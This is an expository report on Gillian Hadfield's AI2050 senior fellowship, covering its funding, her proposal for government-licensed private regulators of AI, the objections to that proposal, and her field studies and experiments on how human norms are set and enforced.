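# Gillian Hadfield's AI2050 Senior Fellowship and its work on regulatory markets and normative infrastructure

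## The award: money, dates and stated purpose

Gillian Hadfield is an economist and legal scholar who studies how human groups make rules and get people to follow them. She has a law degree and a doctorate in economics from Stanford. She taught at the University of Southern California until 2018, then moved to the University of Toronto, where she became the first director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. By 2024 she was at Johns Hopkins University as Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance. ("Alignment" means getting AI systems to act in accordance with human goals and values.) Her main policy proposal, regulatory markets, goes back to her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*. Under this proposal, government licenses private regulators and requires companies to buy their services. In October 2023, a programme called AI2050 awarded her a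 senior fellowship to study a different subject, how to build AI systems that can understand human norms and take part in them.

AI2050 is funded by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy. At the launch in 2022, Schmidt Futures, which then ran the programme, announced that the couple would put $125 million into it over five years, for ambitious work that is hard to fund elsewhere. Schmidt Sciences, another of the couple's philanthropies, runs it now. Fellows start from a "motivating question": it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, so which problems did people solve to get there?

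James Manyika's *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* names ten problems. Manyika, who co-chairs the programme with Eric Schmidt, last updated the list in June 2023, four months before Hadfield's award. The third problem is the safety, control and alignment of increasingly capable AI, and its examples include "challenges of normativity and plasticity". The ninth is whether governments, regulators and other civic institutions can adapt fast enough to keep up with AI. Hadfield has worked on both problems for years, and the programme filed her project under the third.

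On 17 October 2023, Schmidt Futures announced seven senior fellows, including Hadfield, and up to $7 million for their research. The others were the computer scientists Anima Anandkumar and Fei-Fei Li, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, the drug-discovery researcher Kelly Chibale, the artist Stephanie Dinkins, and Tobias Rees, head of the company Limn.

In her February 2026 curriculum vitae, Hadfield lists the senior fellowship at $999,900 for 2023–2025. She also lists two later grants from the same programme: $156,250 from the AI2050 Compute Fund for "Building Normative Infrastructure for AI Alignment" in 2025–2026, and $26,000 from the AI2050 Collaboration Fund in 2025. The three awards total $1,182,150. Schmidt Futures had told the 2023 fellows that they might be eligible for further support as their research developed, and the two smaller grants appear to be that support.

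Hadfield writes "$" for both American and Canadian funders, and she was working in Toronto when she received the award, so the currency of her figure is unclear. A copy of the announcement on her institute's website, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Gillian Hadfield named one of seven AI2050 senior fellows by Schmidt Futures*, gives the $7 million total in US dollars. An equal split among the seven fellows would be $1 million each, $100 more than Hadfield reports, so her fellowship was almost certainly in US dollars too. The exact figure still depends on her own report, because the funder's grantee entry, Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield*, lists the year, programme and university but no amount.

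Peltz (2023), in *Anima Anandkumar and Fei-Fei Li (MS '02, PhD '05) Named AI2050 Senior Fellows*, describes the 2023 awards as individual two-year projects, which fits Hadfield's dates. Schmidt Sciences (2024) was still funding fellows for two years when it named the next cohort. *Fellows Community*, Schmidt Sciences' current list of fellows, gives a three-year term, but that applies to the 2025 cohort. Hadfield still lists the fellowship among her current positions, so she has kept the title beyond the main grant's stated term.

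AI2050 selects fellows through closed nominations, according to Schmidt Sciences' website, so researchers cannot apply. Schmidt Sciences' job advertisement *Associate, AI2050* says that after a nomination, staff assess the candidates and their proposals, carry out due diligence and coordinate expert review. Once funding begins, they keep in touch with the research teams to track progress. Schmidt Sciences describes the work it supports as "open-source and published". This reads more like a description of practice than a contractual term, but it means the results of the grant should be findable.

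### What the project set out to do

The public statement of the project is a single paragraph in her fellow's profile, Schmidt Sciences' *Gillian Hadfield*. The project's technical aim is to work out how to build AI that is "normatively competent", and its second aim is to "ensure that this is how AI systems are in fact built". A million dollars of research can't achieve the second aim alone, because the companies that build AI would have to cooperate. The paragraph doesn't mention regulatory markets. Regulation would be one way to pursue the second aim, so the proposal could fit there, but that is an inference. The biography above the project description does mention her work on legal and regulatory design.

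In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, a 2024 interview for the programme, Hadfield mentions an office with a rule against short sleeves. With some added details, this example can illustrate all of her main terms, which take some getting used to.

Normativity is the human practice of classing behaviour as acceptable or not and getting people to choose what is acceptable. In an office where staff regard bare forearms as wrong, for example, a raised eyebrow or a quiet word keeps most arms covered. Normative infrastructure is the set of institutions and processes by which a group settles, announces and enforces its norms. In the office, it includes the staff handbook, the complaints procedure and talk by the coffee machine. If two colleagues disagree about whether elbow-length sleeves are acceptable and everyone accepts the office manager's ruling, the manager is a classification institution,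 a body or process that the group treats as the authority on whether an act is acceptable. Village elders and supreme courts do the same job on a larger scale. A new recruit shows normative competence by looking at what other people wear, asking when she is unsure, following the rule, and noticing when everyone stops enforcing it.

An AI system with a fixed rule about sleeves would miss the change in August. In the interview, Hadfield criticises the common practice among AI developers, who she argues tend to treat values as facts that they can load into a model. One method she has in mind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training. The other is Constitutional AI, a method of the AI company Anthropic, in which a written set of principles does much of that steering. Hadfield grants that the methods are growing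 more sophisticated, but objects that "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium." She uses "equilibrium" roughly as an economist would, to mean a pattern that holds because each person is responding to what everyone else does, and that shifts when enough of them behave differently. On her account, a written constitution works among humans because courts and citizens keep arguing over what it requires, while a model trained on a list of principles gets the text without that continuing argument.

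Her suggested remedies were still rough ideas in 2024. A model might consult another, more specialised model before doing something doubtful, or quickly assemble "a little jury", and developers might have to bring norms into training from the start instead of adding them in the final stage. The interview contains more theory than evidence. Her one example of failure is Google's Gemini chatbot, which drew German soldiers of 1943 who were not all white men, and a critic could blame that on a badly written instruction rather than a mistaken idea of what values are. A defender of written principles could also point out that developers can revise them, much as legislatures amend statutes. Hadfield thinks periodic revision by a company is not an adequate substitute for a system that interprets its surroundings as it operates, and the grant was meant to fund research into how to build such a system.

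The research programme AI2050 backed in 2023 already had its main concepts. Hadfield gave a talk called "The Clash of Classification Institutions" in March 2018 and another called "The Normative Infrastructure of Cooperation" in December 2020.

### Other money for related work

Hadfield's work also had other funders, and the table lists the grants closest to the subject, with the amounts she reports. For two of them, the Rockefeller Foundation's grant records, *The Governing Council of the University of Toronto 2021* and *The Governing Council of the University of Toronto 2020*, give the same amounts. Both grants went to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, which she directed at the time, for work on how to construct systems of AI governance.

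| Funder | Years | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council of Canada (SSHRC) | 2024–2026 | $114,734 | Adaptive regulation and the democratic accountability of AI |
| Cultural Evolution Society Transformation Fund (with Sarah Mathew) | 2023–2024 | $90,000 | How people make and change rules |
| Meta | 2022–2023 | $675,000 | Value alignment in content recommendations |
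| Rockefeller Foundation | 2021 | $350,000 | Future of AI governance |
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2020 | $210,000 | Future of AI governance |

The amounts in the third column can't simply be added, because they may be in different currencies. SSHRC is a Canadian federal agency and presumably pays in Canadian dollars. The Arizona Board of Regents' *Normative infrastructure as a platform for reinventing social institutions* lists the grant with Mathew, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, as $111,603 from the John Templeton Foundation. Templeton also supplied the Transformation Fund's money, so the funder is the same. The two figures for this grant may differ because they are in different currencies. The fund's grant manager worked at Durham University in England, and £90,000 at $1.24 to the pound is $111,600. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and neither Hadfield nor the Arizona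 board mentions sterling.

The SSHRC and Rockefeller grants are closer in subject to regulatory markets than the AI2050 project is. The Mathew grant overlaps directly with the AI2050 project. In the 2024 interview, Hadfield describes fieldwork among the Turkana of Kenya as part of her AI2050 proposal, and Mathew is a co-author of the Turkana paper published in 2025. The Cultural Evolution Society lists "How do people make and change rules?", with Mathew as principal investigator, among the projects it funded. The deadline for applications to that scheme was 5 January 2022, according to the Society's *Cultural Evolution Funding information sheet* (2021). If the two grants paid for the same fieldwork, as seems likely, at least part of it was planned well over a year before AI2050 named Hadfield a fellow.

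Crediting one funder is also hard for more ordinary reasons. Research money mostly pays for people, who work on several things at once. Hadfield lists three postdoctoral fellows and six doctoral students as current members of her group, without saying which grant supports whom. She also had institutional money from a $500,000 research fund that came with the directorship in Toronto (2019–2024) and a share in a $150,000 award from Johns Hopkins (2025–2027). A paper from 2024 or 2025 with her name on it could have been supported by any of half a dozen sources, and its date alone doesn't show which.

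A paper's acknowledgements usually settle, or nearly settle, whether the fellowship supported it. Authors customarily name their funders there, often with a grant number and the grant holder's initials. The initials matter here because several of Hadfield's co-authors are AI2050 fellows themselves. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an MIT computer scientist who has written with her on norms since at least 2019, became an early career fellow in 2022. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, her co-author on a 2024 *Science* article about regulating advanced AI agents, became a senior fellow, also in 2022. A bare "supported by AI2050" on a joint paper might therefore refer to someone else's award. An acknowledgement that links the programme to Hadfield by name is good evidence that her fellowship contributed, but doesn't show how much. If the authors thank other funders but not AI2050, there is no good reason to credit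 the programme.

### Ties to interested parties

Hadfield advises on AI regulation and has held posts at or received research funding from three companies that build the kind of AI systems her proposals would regulate. She was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. (Her grantee entry at Schmidt Sciences is out of date and still lists her in that role.) Her *Bio* also lists a part-time position as a visiting researcher at Google, in a group called Paradigms of Intelligence. Meta paid for one of her larger research projects, as the table shows.

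Her other significant tie is to Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for state laws under which independent bodies would assess AI systems. Fathom (2025) announced her as a senior adviser in October of that year. In August 2026, she and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argued its case in *Fortune*, writing that AI companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). Hadfield was promoting private regulators long before she joined Fathom, so the post can hardly explain her views. But when she comments on those state laws, she does so as an adviser to one of the groups campaigning for them.

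## The argument for regulatory markets and the objections to it

Hadfield developed the idea of regulatory markets for AI with Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) starts from a gap in spending. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in its 2017 financial year, while the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total. A lot of money and engineering talent was going into building AI, but very little of either went into working out how to regulate it. Clark and Hadfield proposed letting people earn a living by regulating AI.

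The first paper is dated 11 December 2019 and went online in January 2020. Hadfield and Clark rewrote it as *Regulatory Markets* in April 2023, six months before AI2050 named Hadfield a fellow. The finished article, also titled *Regulatory Markets*, appeared in the Winter 2026 issue of the law journal *Jurimetrics* and replaced the draft online in February 2026. None of the three versions names AI2050 or any other funder, and the core of the argument was complete before the award.

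The mechanism has hardly changed since 2019, but the argument for it has. The first paper stressed global reach and used commercial drones as its example. By 2023 the authors presented the proposal as the answer to two "deficits" in existing AI governance. The 2026 article adds a survey of AI law up to 2025, including China's, and an example about biological weapons. The first paper also examined four existing mixtures of public and private regulation, two that had failed and two that looked promising. The 2026 article's discussion of risks keeps only the failures, in a single paragraph.

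### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark use "technical deficit" to mean that no one tells AI developers in operational terms what their systems must do. Canada's toy rules are an example of the detail that is missing. A doll fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No such test exists for "fair" or "robust" AI, and the common statistical measures of fairness conflict, so a system can't satisfy them all. Governments are badly placed to write the tests because the companies hold the relevant knowledge. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) contrasts AI with earlier technologies: a regulator could buy a car and crash it, but outside researchers can't afford to rebuild one of the largest AI models.

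Governments have therefore turned to private standard-setting bodies, which produces the democratic deficit. The EU's AI Act lets companies show compliance by following standards that these bodies write, and Britain and the United States encourage companies to adopt similar ones. Industry experts draft the standards, and most of them work for the companies that will use them. The public can't freely read the standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them. These problems matter little for steam boilers, because everyone agrees that the goal is to prevent explosions. But whether a hiring system discriminates is a political and legal dispute, and Hadfield and Clark want people who answer to voters to settle it.

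China has shown that a government can write technical rules for AI quickly, which complicates the first half of this argument. A Chinese standard already requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse, and to refuse no more than 5% of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark attribute this speed partly to the Communist Party's direct access to companies, which Western governments lack. They add that nobody yet knows how the rules affect the systems' quality and cost.

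### How a regulatory market would work

The government sets an outcome, which may be a number (a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars) or a principle (no unjustified discrimination in hiring). It then licenses several private regulators, for-profit or nonprofit, after each has shown that its methods achieve the outcome. By law, AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but they can choose which and switch later. The regulator turns the outcome into technical requirements, checks its clients against them and, if the law allows, fines those that fall short. The government accepts a company's good standing with its regulator as good standing with the government itself. It audits the regulators and can suspend, restrict or revoke their licences.

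Under ordinary performance-based regulation, government sets the outcome a company must achieve, and the company works out how to achieve it. In a regulatory market, an outside specialist works out the method and is accountable for it.

The 2026 article applies the scheme to the danger that someone uses a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models) to help make a biological weapon. The private regulators would be red-teaming companies, which attack a model to find out what harmful help it will give. Hadfield and Clark offer no figures, so all the numbers in the next paragraph are invented to show how the scheme would work.

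Suppose 10% of novices succeed at a harmless stand-in for weapons work when they have only textbooks and a search engine. The government sets a limit of 12% for novices who also have an AI model, and licenses four red-teaming companies, A, B, C and D, as regulators. A developer hires A for $4 million a year. In A's trial 18% succeed, so A withholds approval until the developer strengthens its safeguards and the figure falls to 11%. Months later, the licensing agency runs its own trials on five models that A has approved, and three exceed the limit. A loses its licence, and its clients have 90 days to sign with another regulator. Most choose B, which has automated much of the testing and charges $2 million.

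Hadfield and Clark also want private regulators to work across borders. In their example, seven firms regulate facial recognition for equal treatment of demographic groups. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in use, and one convenes jury-like panels. Canada licenses all seven, Japan rejects the panels, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the firms that look only at training data. A company that signs with one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, although each country may set its own demographic targets. The countries don't have to agree on a common standard, which Hadfield and Clark consider hopeless in most fields.

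### Lenient regulators and paying clients

A company that must buy regulation but can choose the seller has an obvious reason to pick the most lenient one. Clark and Hadfield reply that private regulators would compete on price and convenience, not quality, because their licences would fix the results they must achieve. This holds only as long as government enforces those results, and Clark and Hadfield's own historical examples show private regulation failing when it doesn't.

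Starting in the 1930s, American financial regulators wrote private credit ratings into their rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy bonds with low ratings. In the 1970s the rating agencies stopped charging investors and began charging bond issuers. In 2008 whole classes of mortgage securities fell very quickly from the top rating to junk. Clark and Hadfield blame the lack of oversight. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had shielded the agencies from lawsuits, and a 2006 law barred it from regulating their methods. Clark and Hadfield warn that without strong oversight, private regulators may compete only by lowering their standards. They give the example of the rating agency S&P, which damaged its reputation when errors forced it to withdraw ratings, then recovered by issuing more optimistic ratings than its rivals. They also argue that so many financial rules depended on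 the ratings that a threat to withdraw an agency's approval wasn't credible. It could become just as hard to withdraw approval from a private AI regulator that oversees a third of the industry.

The other failure Clark and Hadfield discuss involves Boeing. Before the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration let aircraft manufacturers manage the staff who certified their own aircraft. Government investigators found that one inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing this work, had reviewed nine of them in a year. Clark and Hadfield answer that a private regulator would be a separate firm and would not take orders from the manufacturer's managers.

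*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law & AI, objects that developers would typically select and pay the bodies that certify them, which gives those bodies a financial reason to be lenient. Personal ties could make this worse, because Clark and Hadfield hope that safety staff will leave AI companies to found private regulators (they suggest that OpenAI's safety team might), and these people would be inspecting their former colleagues.

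Hadfield gives her fullest reply to the objection about capture in the 2026 paper. She accepts that private regulators will want to please clients, and sees this as partly a benefit because it pushes them to make regulation cheaper. But a private regulator that fails its targets or takes bribes loses its whole market at once. Public regulators have their own weaknesses, including campaign finance, the revolving door with industry, and budgets that depend on politics. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely under her system and may well be less likely.

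That is a modest claim, and she supports it with an argument rather than data. The argument depends on how often government catches a bad regulator. If leniency brings in an extra $5 million and the licence is worth $50 million (again, invented figures), a regulator that cares only about money stays honest only if it expects more than a 10% chance of losing the licence. The inspector who reviewed nine of nearly 400 people covered about 2% of them.

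### A model of vigilant regulators

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, used evolutionary game theory to study which payments would keep private regulators alert. In this kind of model, players in a population copy those who are doing better. Their model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can spend 1 extra unit on good testing tools, which catch an unsafe company 60% of the time in the main example, or save the money and catch nobody. Companies see which kind of regulator they face before deciding how to behave. In the most important case, they work safely under a careful regulator and cut corners under a careless one.

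The government can pay regulators in two ways. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant incentive" goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from one that missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, a regulator whose clients cut corners only when they can get away with it would earn the following:

| Payment rule | Careful regulator | Careless regulator |
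|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant incentive | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail because a careful regulator deters its clients from acting unsafely, so it catches no one, earns no bounty and still has to pay for its tools. Under the vigilant rule, it keeps the 1.2 units, which more than covers the extra cost of careful work. In general, the payment has to exceed c/(1 − p²), where c is that extra cost and p is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. Here c is 1 and p is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough.

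In the simulations, companies behaved much the same under bounties as they would have with no regulatory market. Vigilant incentives made careful regulators common, though not universal, where society gains from more caution. Where the risks were low, these incentives slowed companies down needlessly and did slight harm. They also failed to support careful regulators whose clients were always unsafe. In the model, such a regulator loses about 0.57 units, so it abandons good tools. A much larger payment would prevent this but would also cause more needless regulation.

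A revocable licence works much like a vigilant incentive, since the regulator keeps its income until the government catches it failing. In that respect the model supports Hadfield and Clark's design. But it doesn't address the worry about lenient regulators, because it matches companies with regulators instead of letting them choose. It also assumes the government finds out when a regulator has missed something, which Bova and colleagues stress would require strong public monitoring.

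### Measuring outcomes and finding enough regulators

Hadfield argues that government can supervise private regulators, even though it struggles to supervise AI companies, because one can judge a result without knowing how to produce it. This is plausible for road accidents or fraudulent payments, which are frequent and countable. Biological attacks are too rare for an agency to license regulators by counting them, so it has to rely on a proxy, such as the novices in the example above, and argue about whether that proxy predicts the actual risk.

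In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark propose that a group of experts, rather than a numerical threshold, should at first determine whether a red-teaming company's work "warrants high confidence" that a model can't be misused in this way. The experts would add more specific requirements as the science improved. This is a sensible way to begin, but the experts would need much of the knowledge that governments lack, and that lack is the reason for the proposal. Hadfield and Clark concede that the state would still have to recruit technical staff. Hadfield adds that an agency could demand any data it wanted from its licensees, and that each private regulator would have an interest in exposing rivals who cheat. Both points help, but a rival can only expose cheating that someone knows how to detect. The proposal looks strongest for common, countable harms, but Hadfield and Clark chose a rare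 catastrophe as their main example.

A more practical difficulty is that there may be too few AI companies for regulators to compete over. Hadfield and Clark imagine government overseeing five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies. For competition to work, each regulator needs several clients and a real fear of losing them. They admit that if only two or three companies develop a certain kind of AI, those companies can hardly support several regulators. Frontier models come close to that situation. Hadfield and Clark suggest caps on market share, rules that make switching easy, and a global market large enough for more regulators to survive.

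Competition between regulators can easily fail to develop, as it did in England and Wales. Under a 2007 law, a public board approves the bodies that regulate lawyers, and there were nine when Clark and Hadfield wrote. But each body was tied to a professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, so a lawyer would have had to retrain to switch regulators. New kinds of legal business did well, but the regulators worked much as before.

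Medical devices are a more encouraging precedent. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States accept a single audit of a manufacturer by a private auditor, and the governments audit the auditors. By August 2018 there were 14 auditors, and the number of manufacturers taking part had grown from 222 to 2,711 in about twenty months. However, the auditors check whether manufacturers comply with detailed quality standards, not whether patients are safer. Clark and Hadfield thought it was too early to judge the results.

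Hadfield's 2026 paper adds another precedent, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American securities brokers under SEC supervision. FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC approves its rules instead of measuring its outcomes. So none of these precedents involves regulators competing vigorously under a government that tests their results. Hadfield and Clark's central claim, that such competition would produce better ways of regulating, has not been tested directly.

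### Insurance as an alternative

The AI Frontiers essay proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a developer's safety pays for the mistake out of its own capital, whereas a certifier collects its fee either way. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gives fire insurance as an example. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets nothing for protecting them, so homeowners spend too little on fire safety. A company that insures the whole street saves on claims from every house, so it has good reason to push for fire-resistant improvements.

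Insurers would first have to know what they were insuring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that they can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern them or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never developed a way to verify their customers' security. An insurer also has limited capital, and damage beyond what would bankrupt it costs it nothing more, so it has too little reason to worry about the worst cases.

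Private regulators would collect the kind of information that insurers lack, so the two schemes may need each other. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) groups insurance and auditing with procurement and due diligence as market tools for use alongside ordinary regulation. A licensed regulator could supply evidence to an insurer, which would lose money if it accepted bad evidence. Combining the two schemes would answer part of the AI Frontiers objection, though developers would have to pay for both.

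### The Toronto workshop

On 15 April 2024, 33 experts from various sectors in Canada and the United States met in Toronto to work out how governments might put regulatory markets into practice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield had led, hosted the meeting. Its summary, *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?*, says that the experts used design-thinking exercises, methods for imagining possible futures, and open discussion. Hadfield presented the idea and later co-wrote the report.

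The participants found that governments lacked technical expertise, clear goals for safe AI, and procedures quick enough to oversee private regulators. The market lacked a licensing system, insurance arrangements and clear guidance. The report recommends pilot projects to test licensing and evaluation in real settings. It also recommends building on existing institutions and continuing cooperation between government, industry and others.

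The summary gives weak evidence that the idea is already spreading. The Canadian telecoms company TELUS worked with Armilla AI on an outside evaluation of its customer-service chatbot in two languages, covering performance, robustness, bias and fairness. This shows that a company can find a competent outside tester, but it is little evidence of whether a government could license such testers or revoke their licences.

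A workshop like this is good at finding missing parts, and several of the gaps it found are also in the authors' own list of risks. It can't show how a private regulator behaves when a large client threatens to leave. It also wasn't a neutral test of the idea, because according to the summary the question is "not whether this model can work, but how to make it work", and whether the model can work was the point in dispute. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* describes a similar event, held in Paris in February 2026, on the independent verification organizations that appear in recent state laws. Hadfield was again the opening speaker.

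### Registers for models and agents

In her 2026 paper, accepted by *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, Hadfield places regulatory markets within a larger programme. She argues that lawmakers focus on what the rules for AI should be and neglect the institutions that produce and apply rules. Besides regulatory markets, she proposes two public registers. The paper lists no funder.

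One register would cover frontier models. Hadfield first proposed it in July 2023, three months before the AI2050 award, with the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. Developers would confidentially tell the government the model's size, how much computing power they had used, the amount and sources of the data, the tests they had run, and what they knew about the model's abilities and risks. They wouldn't have to pass any test. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee has the right to work, and would face penalties if they didn't. The government could quickly halt most commercial use of a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

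The register could also strengthen a regulatory market, although Hadfield doesn't make the connection in detail. A licensing agency that receives information directly from developers doesn't have to rely entirely on what private regulators report. The off-switch has gaps. Criminals won't check the register, and Hadfield leaves open whether a business that downloads a model and runs it only for its own purposes should have to.

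The other register would cover AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a general instruction by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. When Hadfield wrote in mid-2025, an agent such as OpenAI's Operator still needed its user to enter a name and card details for each purchase. She was concerned with agents that would trade for days without supervision. A supplier cheated by such an agent would need to know whom to sue. Corporations raised the same problem, and the law solved it by making them register a name and an address where a court can deliver papers. Registration could link each agent to a responsible person or company in the same way. Hadfield adds that if legislatures went further and let agents own property and be sued in their own names, the agents would also need assets or insurance to pay what they owed.

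## Field studies and experiments on norms

Hadfield's project depends on her claim that human values are an equilibrium, which an AI system has to keep track of and follow instead of working from a fixed list. In the 2024 interview with Schmidt Sciences, she gives the example of a bus ride to work, where passengers notice whether anyone gives up a seat for a pregnant woman and how the others react when nobody does. A model that writes a summary on request doesn't get this kind of information.

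Fieldwork and experiments can test the part of the claim about people. The part about machines is harder to test, and most of the evidence so far comes from simple games and small language models.

### Elders' rulings among the Turkana

The Turkana are herders in Kenya who keep order informally. Their elders settle disputes, but a ruling has little force unless other people help carry it out. Hadfield studied this system with Sarah Mathew, Samir Reynolds and Danson Mwangi, a researcher at the Institute for Primate Research in Nairobi. They used vignettes, short invented cases followed by questions about what the listener would do. In one, the elders order a man who stole a goat to pay three goats, and the interviewer asks whether the listener would help the person owed the goats collect them.

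The vignettes differed in how the elders had reached their decision. Custom requires them to announce the meeting in all the villages, and in some versions they hadn't done so. Hadfield says in the interview that people were very clear that they wouldn't feel the same obligation to help in those cases. She doesn't give percentages.

So the same penalty for the same theft may or may not bind people, depending on the procedure followed. An AI system that had memorised "three goats for one" could state the penalty but not predict whether the neighbours would back it. The procedure also allows the penalty to change. In a hypothetical case, if the elders called a proper meeting after a drought and cut the penalty to two goats, people would presumably enforce the new one, as the theory predicts.

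*Normative Infrastructure Supports Within-Group Adaptation Among the Turkana* (Hadfield, Mathew and Mwangi, 2024), a conference abstract covering 202 subjects, suggests that competition between groups favoured those with good "meta-norms", or rules for making and enforcing rules. This would help explain how norms can change rapidly inside a group. The usual explanation of useful norms, that groups with better norms outcompete the others, can't account for such change because competition only selects among norms that some group already has. The full study appeared in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in 2025. Hadfield lists it under a title that states its conclusion, *Meta-norms generate stable yet adaptable normative social order in a politically decentralized society*.

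Vignettes record what people say they would do at one moment, so they can't show a norm changing. Part of the finding was also not new, since Mathew (2017) had used the same method among the Turkana and found that people regarded a punishment as legitimate if the community had agreed on it and the right group administered it. They also disapproved of anyone who punished too harshly or failed to punish at all. A defender of written values could add that "announce the meeting in all villages" is a fairly fixed rule that someone could write down.

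Another study that Mathew co-wrote poses a more serious challenge to Hadfield's account. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, studied the Derung people of southern China, who divide their harvest according to a norm they dislike. They follow it mainly because they want to keep to tradition, and they don't expect that breaking it would lead to punishment or a failure of coordination. An AI system that learned norms by watching for disapproval would find little evidence of this one. Hadfield's account works best for norms that people actively enforce, and some norms evidently persist without enforcement.

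The Turkana work has the clearest connection to the fellowship of any study in this section, because Hadfield named it as part of her AI2050 proposal. The proposal shows how she planned to use the grant, but not which funder paid for the interviews. The curriculum vitae of Mathew (2024) is further evidence that the Templeton-backed fund paid for them. It titles the funded project "Normative infrastructure as a platform for reinventing social institutions" and lists a talk by Mwangi at the fund's closing conference in September 2024.

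### Judging facts and judging rules

As a shortcut, developers who want a model to detect rule-breaking can ask people factual questions about each example, such as whether a skirt is short, and then have a program apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, including Hadfield, tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly if the example breaks the rule.

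The researchers wrote four codes, for office or school clothing, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each code banned anything that had at least one of three features. A dog, for instance, broke the code if it was large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking. The researchers collected 2,000 images or comments for each code, and 20 people judged each item in each version of the task. They recruited the 3,373 participants, all living in the United States or Canada, through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

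One group only reported which features were present. The other group saw the code, judged whether the item broke it and then gave reasons. People were consistently more lenient when they judged violations of the code directly, although the two methods should logically agree. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Of the meals that people found hard to classify, 63% received significantly different verdicts under the two methods.

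Suppose that 12 of 20 people tick at least one banned feature for a particular dog, while only 9 of 20 in the other group say it breaks the code (the figures are invented). If the majority decides, the dog is evicted under the factual method but stays under the direct method. A model trained on the factual answers will learn to evict similar dogs.

Balagopalan and colleagues trained models on both kinds of label and found this effect for all four codes. Models trained on factual labels predicted too many violations. The loss of accuracy was as large as from corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, switching a small model to the right labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model trained on the factual labels improved it by only 2.1%.

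The gap remained when the researchers told the first group what the judgements were for, and when they changed the order of the questions. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict is close because a mistake might harm someone. People may see a factual mistake, by contrast, as merely describing the world wrongly. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. The codes were also fictional, and nobody's housing depended on the answers. Balagopalan and colleagues suspect that developers commonly use factual labels in this way, although they found only a few documented examples.

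This is good evidence that applying a norm is a different task from reporting a fact, and in that respect it supports Hadfield. But the recommended remedy is to collect better labels by asking people for verdicts under carefully chosen conditions, and then to train on those labels. A developer could do this and still produce a model that misses any change in norms after the survey. The paper appeared in May 2023, five months before the award, so Hadfield's fellowship did not pay for it.

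### Simulated agents with an altar

If norms shift, a machine needs a way to find the current ones. *Altared Environments*, a 2024 conference draft from Hadfield's line of research, tests one way in a simulated world where 16 software agents learn by trial and error. It builds on a 2022 study by Koster, Hadfield-Menell, Hadfield and colleagues, in which the environment rewarded agents for enforcing a rule they couldn't see. That study found that even "silly" rules, which bring no material benefit, helped agents learn to enforce and comply with rules.

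In the newer game, agents plant and eat berries of three colours. An agent gets 2 points for eating its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. Berries ripen fastest when the whole field is one colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Planting earns no points, so each agent does better if the others do it. Agents can "zap" one another, which takes 10 points from the target.

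The researchers compared three versions:

| Version | What agents can see | Result for an agent that zaps another |
|---|---|---|
| Free sanctioning | No rule | Nothing |
| Hidden rule | No rule, although red is the approved colour | +10 if the target had not planted red, −10 if it had |
| Altar | A patch in the middle of the map showing red berries | Same as under the hidden rule |

The altar is a very simple classification institution. At first it means nothing to the agents. An agent that steps on it keeps the image in memory, and can learn that zapping earns a reward when the target's colour differs from the altar's.

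Agents with an altar scored highest and stayed ahead of the hidden-rule group throughout training. The score counts points from eating berries minus penalties for being zapped, and excludes points for zapping others. With free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. Both of the other groups turned more than 95% of the field red, but several agents in the hidden-rule group still didn't plant or planted another colour. That group gradually stopped punishing anyone, while agents with an altar punished offenders more often as training went on.

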